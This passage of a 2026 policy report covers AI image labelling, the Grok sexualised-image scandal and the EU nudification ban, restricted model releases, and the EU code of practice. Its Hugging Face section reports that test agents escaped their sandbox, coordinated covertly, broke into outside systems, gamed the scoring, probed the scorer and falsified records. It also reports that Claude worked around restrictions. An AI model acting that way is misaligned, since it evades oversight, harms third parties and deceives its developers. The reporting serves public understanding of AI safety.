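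Labelling is also less demanding for companies. A developer may have to delay or give up a product if testing reveals a serious danger, but it can still release an image after labelling it. The label may stop viewers from taking a fake for a photograph, but it does little for someone whose face appears in a sexual image, because the image can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake.

### The gap left by open-weight generators

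Rijsbosch and colleagues tried five popular open models through Hugging Face's built-in interface, and none marked its images. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had removed from the site in 2024 but was evidently available there again. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have included watermarking in the software for some of their models, but many apps that used those models produced images with no detectable mark. Developers who build apps from open models decide whether to keep the marking.

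Article 50 has no exemption for open-source systems, but it applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, and does not require the developer of the underlying model to mark output. Someone who turns an open model into a public app has to mark its output, while a private person running the same model at home does not. California's wider definition will cover more small apps, but neither government can change the copies of models already on people's computers.

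A missing label is weak evidence that an image wasn't made by AI. OpenAI's checking tool gives no firm result when it finds no mark, because the image may have lost its marks or come from another company's generator. Wider labelling could make unmarked fakes more convincing if people come to assume that AI images always carry a label.

California's rule for cameras is meant to help identify genuine photographs rather than AI-generated images. If most genuine photographs carried a signed record of the device and time, viewers could treat a missing record as a reason for doubt, whichever model had made the image. That would take many years, because people will keep using older cameras and the rule only requires manufacturers to offer the record as an option. Platforms would also have to preserve the record when someone uploads the picture.

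## Grok's sexualised images and the bans that followed

Companies have to stop their tools from making fake sexual images, because labelling them is not enough. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed sexual content that rivals refused. Users could also ask Grok's account on X, the social network that xAI owns, to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly.

### The images and the estimates

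On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that one user had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The counts came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent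 of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, found that about 65 percent were sexualised, and applied that share to everything Grok had posted. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted people in swimwear or underwear. According to Red Hot Cyber, an OpenAI model sorted the images, and people checked all those that seemed to show children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Because 101 is a small number of cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 due to sampling error alone.

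Neither method could establish whether the people pictured had consented, so these are not counts of illegal images. Musk had sued the centre in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending. The Times analysed the images separately and also found well over a million.

The looser rules may have increased engagement on X. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

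### What came before each restriction

X and xAI tightened Grok's rules twice in January. The table sets these changes beside the main official actions.

| January 2026 | Official action | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | |
| 8–9 | Ofcom's deadline arrives | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
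| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation into xAI | Late that day, the company announces limits on image editing for all users |
| 16 | California's attorney general orders xAI to stop | |
| 26 | The European Commission opens proceedings against X | |

The first restriction came before either country blocked Grok and before Ofcom's formal investigation, but governments were already complaining and Ofcom (2026) had demanded an answer by 9 January. Public anger and the threat of official action were apparently enough to make X reduce the number of images, though it kept the feature for paying users.

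The second restriction was broader. X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to create images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". By then two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom was investigating. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported the California investigation on the morning of 14 January, Pacific time, and Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) says the company announced the restriction late the same day. The California investigation may have affected the timing, but the company had probably started work on the change earlier. The Commission's proceedings came too late to explain either restriction, unless X acted because it expected them.

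It is not possible to tell from the dates how much effect the blocks had and how much the British investigation had. A company loses users as soon as it is blocked, while Ofcom can impose a fine only after months of procedure. The fine can be up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X offered assurances about safeguards. In Britain, a court would have to approve a block, and Ofcom says the law sets a high bar because blocking can restrict freedom of expression. A government that can quickly block a chatbot over sexual images could also block one over political speech.

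Apple and Google could have pressured xAI in many countries at once. On 9 January, three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps remained available.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The January limits mainly affected what Grok posted in public. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

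For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after the new limits were introduced. They invented scenarios in which the person in the photograph was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the change. In one request quoted by The Independent, a reporter asked Grok to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini and said that she had not been asked for permission. Grok made the picture. The test shows that Grok could produce such images even when the request stated that the person had not consented, but it does not measure how often this happened for ordinary users.

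X was also slow to remove images that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the centre's sample were still public (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open the image.

### British and American law

British law had a gap similar to the one in X's restrictions. The Online Safety Act broadly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that makes an image for one user, without searching the web, can fall outside the act's rules on illegal content. Ofcom said on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. That day, Britain's privacy regulator opened its own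 investigation into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok.

Three days later, it became an offence in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Sharing such an image, or threatening to, was already a crime, even if AI had made it. The new offence applies to the person who requests the image, while the Online Safety Act applies to the service.

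Ofcom has not yet penalised X over Grok. Its researchers tested Grok on X with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and reported no findings against X (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). By then, X had fixed a flaw in its age checks that Ofcom found during the investigation, but the flaw had little to do with the Grok scandal. Ofcom had earlier fined a nudification site, which uses AI to remove clothes from photographs, for lacking robust age checks.

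California Attorney General Rob Bonta could act quickly because he already had laws to use. His letter to xAI cited state decency laws and a deepfake pornography law that had taken effect only two weeks before, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Like the older British rules, the act mainly covers publication, so it does little about images that users make and keep.

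xAI also faces lawsuits. Vergnolle cites claims that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails" and accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, the problem that had led LAION to withdraw its dataset.

### How the EU banned nudification tools

The Commission's January case relies on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One question in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) is whether X should have submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform. Such a requirement would be a release norm with legal force. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". On 3 December she was still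 waiting for the outcome of the case.

Members of the European Parliament also wanted to ban the tools themselves. They sought to do so through the Digital Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal, to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. EU law had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency, and Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers responsible for the bill, told Euronews (2026) that there seemed to be a "lacuna in the law".

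Parliament announced in mid-January that it would push for a ban, and its committees adopted the amendment on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews. The full Parliament then approved its position on the bill by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May. The ban became law as part of a package that mostly loosened the AI Act, and being in that package let it move much faster than a separate bill probably would have.

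The AI Act's ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits placing systems that generate such material on the market, putting them into service or using them.

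The EU ban applies to companies that sell tools for making such images and to deployers that use AI systems to make them. It also applies to providers of general tools that lack reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This last group could include xAI. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection and safe prompt design as examples of adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to label AI content.

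On a plain reading, many of January's images might still be legal under the ban, because a picture of an adult in a bikini does not show intimate parts and need not show sexual activity. X's own rule is stricter on this point, since it forbids editing real people into revealing clothing. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

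### The first days of the ban

On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The tenth site, which appeared to have gone, was subject to Estonian law.

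One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' operators had known about the ban for months, and most had evidently not left voluntarily. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI, and many countries have been slow to set up their part. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, established its AI office only five months before the ban began.

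On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also announced formal questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudification apps (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). An obscure website can ignore a European fine more easily than it can replace the visitors it gets from a search engine.

Vergnolle doubts that adding new laws is better than enforcing existing ones. Her argument is strong for X, which was already subject to the Digital Services Act when the scandal began. It is weaker for small nudification sites, because they do not have the duties of very large platforms and the new ban forbids their whole business.

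### Why governments acted quickly

The victims were identifiable, and some, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, were powerful. The harm had already happened, so nobody had to predict it or argue about what a test result meant. Many of the images were already illegal to share, so regulators could start work within days. Grok also posted its images on X, where users could see them and journalists could count them.

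Most of xAI's competitors had no reason to object to a ban. Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the bill in the European Parliament, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that most providers already had measures against such images and would need to change little to comply. Meta and OpenAI both told Reuters that they had safeguards. Most of the industry had kept to the norm while xAI loosened its rules, which made the problem easier to fix than if every developer had done the same. It also means that the ban's effect is better judged by what happens to Grok and the nudification sites than by whether the large developers comply.

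### Tools that people run privately

The ban has much less effect on open-weight image generators that people run at home, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, because no app store, search engine or company can refuse a request. As with labelling, the AI Act's duties for deployers don't cover purely personal use. Britain's offence of creating intimate images does apply to private individuals, but the police have to learn that an image exists, and the victim may never find out if its maker keeps it private.

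## Limits on release and training after the 2026 incidents

The EU banned nudification tools after people had used them on real victims. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model before anyone outside the company had misused it. By autumn, companies and governments were also worried about what models did while developers were still training and testing them.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

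On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking ability. Nearly 50 partners joined the programme, Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The aim was to give the software industry time to fix flaws in its products before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

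*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. It pointed out that society had since adjusted to much stronger models, but allowed that Anthropic's caution might be justified. The case for caution was stronger in 2026 because Mythos had already found flaws in software that billions of people use, while OpenAI had been predicting how people might misuse GPT-2.

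Anthropic widened access in June by inviting about 150 more organisations. By 1 September, the public could use a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while Mythos relaxes those limits for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Within five months, Anthropic had gone from restricting access to the model to restricting some of its uses.

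In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, and the company relied on classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let the US government test their most advanced models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June gave the government a month with each model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). In August, the White House decided to show the framework's details only to companies that might take part (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Early government access became common among large American developers, but the public cannot tell what a model has to do to pass,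 or whether failing would delay its release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the hosting site. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden text, or flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

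OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But the agents could fetch software from an internal server, and they found ways to use the server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Agents that were stuck on a task used the messages to pool their work. Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the messages.

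OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The table combines the company's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed late in the month, but the leaders of the July response did not know how much the agents were communicating |
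| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software server | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Restored their message board, found exposed login details online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
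| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and it disclosed its role on 21 July |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. The agents took limited private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into an account at another service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

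*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore looked for information about the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

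In their reasoning, many agents also classed the attack as unethical or outside their task before they joined it. A few refused to join. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small trials of the technique.

OpenAI had protected its public products better than its own tests. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make such attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

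Competition may have contributed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that executives had called for faster testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. According to the same report, OpenAI ignored warnings from its staff months before the attack. If so, the company took the same shortcut as in the two-company example, but within the testing itself. Every pledge from 2023 and 2024 encouraged more testing for dangerous abilities, but none prevented a test from causing the damage.

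### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI published its findings, although California's SB 53 did not require it to report the incident. It also let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, the testing non-profit, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They took no payment. OpenAI first planned to host them at its offices for two days, then extended the visit to six. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, and they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth.

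OpenAI also decided what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had handled its own investigation or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

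OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. One such note concerns how the main model was trained and used. They could not run that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves.

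Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis, thought it was too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them.

The investigators' report still added to OpenAI's. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the attack, whereas the investigators concluded that learning about the scorer mattered more. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and it gave outsiders much more information than a system card does. But the report can support only OpenAI's description of one week in July, and the evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem comes from the company itself.

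### Limits on training and testing

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). For two weeks it stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI says that the pause applied to its latest models intended for release and that it moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

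OpenAI also changed the rules for work that continued. Software must now monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would make an alert like the one in June harder to dismiss, if OpenAI classed it among the most severe.

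These measures did not stop another research model from gaining limited internet access less than four weeks later, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The second pause shows that the August repairs were inadequate, but also that OpenAI was willing to stop again after a smaller incident.

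Anthropic adopted a similar rule after its own problems. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

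Isolating tests from the internet can make them less informative, because they may not show how a model behaves when it is connected. A company that finds its tests have this problem will have a reasonable argument for reconnecting them, and its rivals may find the argument convincing too.

### Limits on release

OpenAI also applied a stricter standard to a finished product. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

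OpenAI tested a model, disliked the results and gave up a planned launch, which is the kind of decision the Seoul commitments were supposed to produce. It gave up little, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI now requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It supports these reviews with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

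A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot vet its users, so it needs a different method. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the increase by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

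The weights became public on 4 November, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot's precaution therefore makes misuse somewhat harder but doesn't prevent it. It also seems to have done little harm to the model's general ability. Raschka (December 2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If other open-weight developers conclude that they can remove such material without falling behind, the practice could spread without a law requiring it.

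### Which limits more than one company shared

| Limit | Applies to | Companies | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos for selected organisations only | Release | Anthropic | Anthropic, which has opened a version with stricter safeguards to the public |
| Government tests before release | Release | Google, Microsoft and xAI in the May agreements | Each company, since taking part is voluntary |
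| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Release | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Reviews before staff use and before release | Internal use and release | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Cyberattack material removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Training, to make release safer | Moonshot | Moonshot for future models, and anyone able to retrain this one |
| Pauses in August and September | Training and testing | OpenAI | Both have ended |
| No live internet access | Frontier training at OpenAI, internal evaluations at Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company separately |

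Cutting models off from the internet is the closest thing here to a new norm, because two leading developers adopted it within weeks of each other. They did so independently, after different incidents and for different stages of their work, and neither promised the other that it would continue. Early government testing covers more companies, but it applies to finished models. It would not have prevented the July attack, because the main model involved was never going to be released.

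The incidents changed practice quickly because OpenAI saw what skipping precautions could lead to, including delays to its research and a class action over the attack. Its rivals can learn from that without going through it themselves, but they may also decide that it was only OpenAI's problem. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon, and not all of their developers have had an incident.

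By early December, the new rules had been in place for two to four months, and no rival had openly abandoned similar precautions to get ahead. The rules meet the second test for a reversal, because practice changed, but they do not yet meet the fourth.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a joint promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although Duball lists xAI instead of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. President Trump also signed the accord and called it "morally binding".

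*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. The companies were under pressure to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

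The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An outside auditor that assesses them independently.
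4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls.

The one-page text had no timetable. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
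| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee check compliance |

The Accord is more than a bare pledge like the one of 2023, because anyone can check in January whether a company has announced its plan, as METR could check who had published a safety framework after Seoul. It also covers training, which is when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, and it assigns people inside and outside each company to look for failures. A director who has received an auditor's warning cannot easily claim ignorance after an accident. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered.

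An auditor makes it more likely that failures in a company's controls will be detected, but the Accord sets no fine for them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignores the Accord. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The FTC is the agency that can treat a broken public promise as deception. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

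The companies also set the standard. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so weak controls that work as designed could pass. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each of the six companies could have its own. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

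The Accord also doesn't cover the most permissive developers. Moonshot and the other Chinese companies have not joined, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon. Congress is unlikely to extend the Accord to them soon. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could join. The first test for the six companies that have joined is whether they hire auditors by 31 December. They have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

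## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires many of the same precautions as the White House Accord but, unlike the Accord, sets fines for companies that ignore it. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies an optional way to show that they comply.

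### Binding duties and an optional code

Article 53 of the act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

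The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, in a statement reproduced with the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, the AI Office will have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier.

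The act states its duties in general terms, and the code supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Signers fill in a standard form recording how they built a model, what data they used and how they license it. Free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.
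- **Copyright.** Signers collect only material they can lawfully access when they crawl the web, respect owners' refusals, try to prevent output that infringes copyright, and handle complaints, as the law firm BCLP explains.
- **Safety and security.** This chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has all its duties under the act and must prove its compliance in another way. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, non-signers can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Refusing to sign may therefore create extra work for a company, unlike staying out of the Seoul commitments, which avoided it.

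### The safety chapter, step by step

Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk. A provider that has signed the code then has four weeks to approve a safety framework, and must do so at least two weeks before launch. In the framework, the provider sets measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

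Before launch, the signer carries out a full risk assessment, which has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. The company tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a margin for error. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

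This ties release to test results, which the 2023 White House commitments did not do. The company still chooses the criteria, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to justify them to a regulator that can demand evidence.

The third step is a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The company includes test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators, or explains why it used none. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months.

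A signer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The public waited about that long for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

After launch, the company has to monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better for outsiders than those OpenAI set for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. But the company doesn't have to provide this access if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one it has already assessed.

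Signers must also report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
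| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond existing industry practice and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it. This is partly because signers often have to use state-of-the-art methods, which the code defines as better than what providers generally accept as best practice. If one company develops a better test, its rivals may have to adopt it.

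One of the code's rules could loosen security across the industry. A company does not have to follow the code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because thieves would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But it also means that when one developer releases open weights, it can lower the security standard for other developers' less capable models.

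### What only the regulator sees

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full text, apart from anything national security law protects | A summary, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | The first report and all updates | Nothing under the code |
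| Detailed records of a model's design, tests and safeguards | Access on request for at least ten years | Nothing under the code |
| Summary of training data | The published version | The published version |

Companies can also remove anything from the public summaries that is commercially sensitive or would weaken their safeguards. A detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help someone misuse the model, and companies may tell a regulator things they would not tell a competitor.

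Researchers and journalists cannot check most of what companies report, even though outsiders found the illegal images in LAION-5B and several of the missing safety reports of 2025. The code also might not have prevented all of those lapses, because signers need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. OpenAI might have been able to use this exception for GPT-4.1.

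### What changed between the drafts

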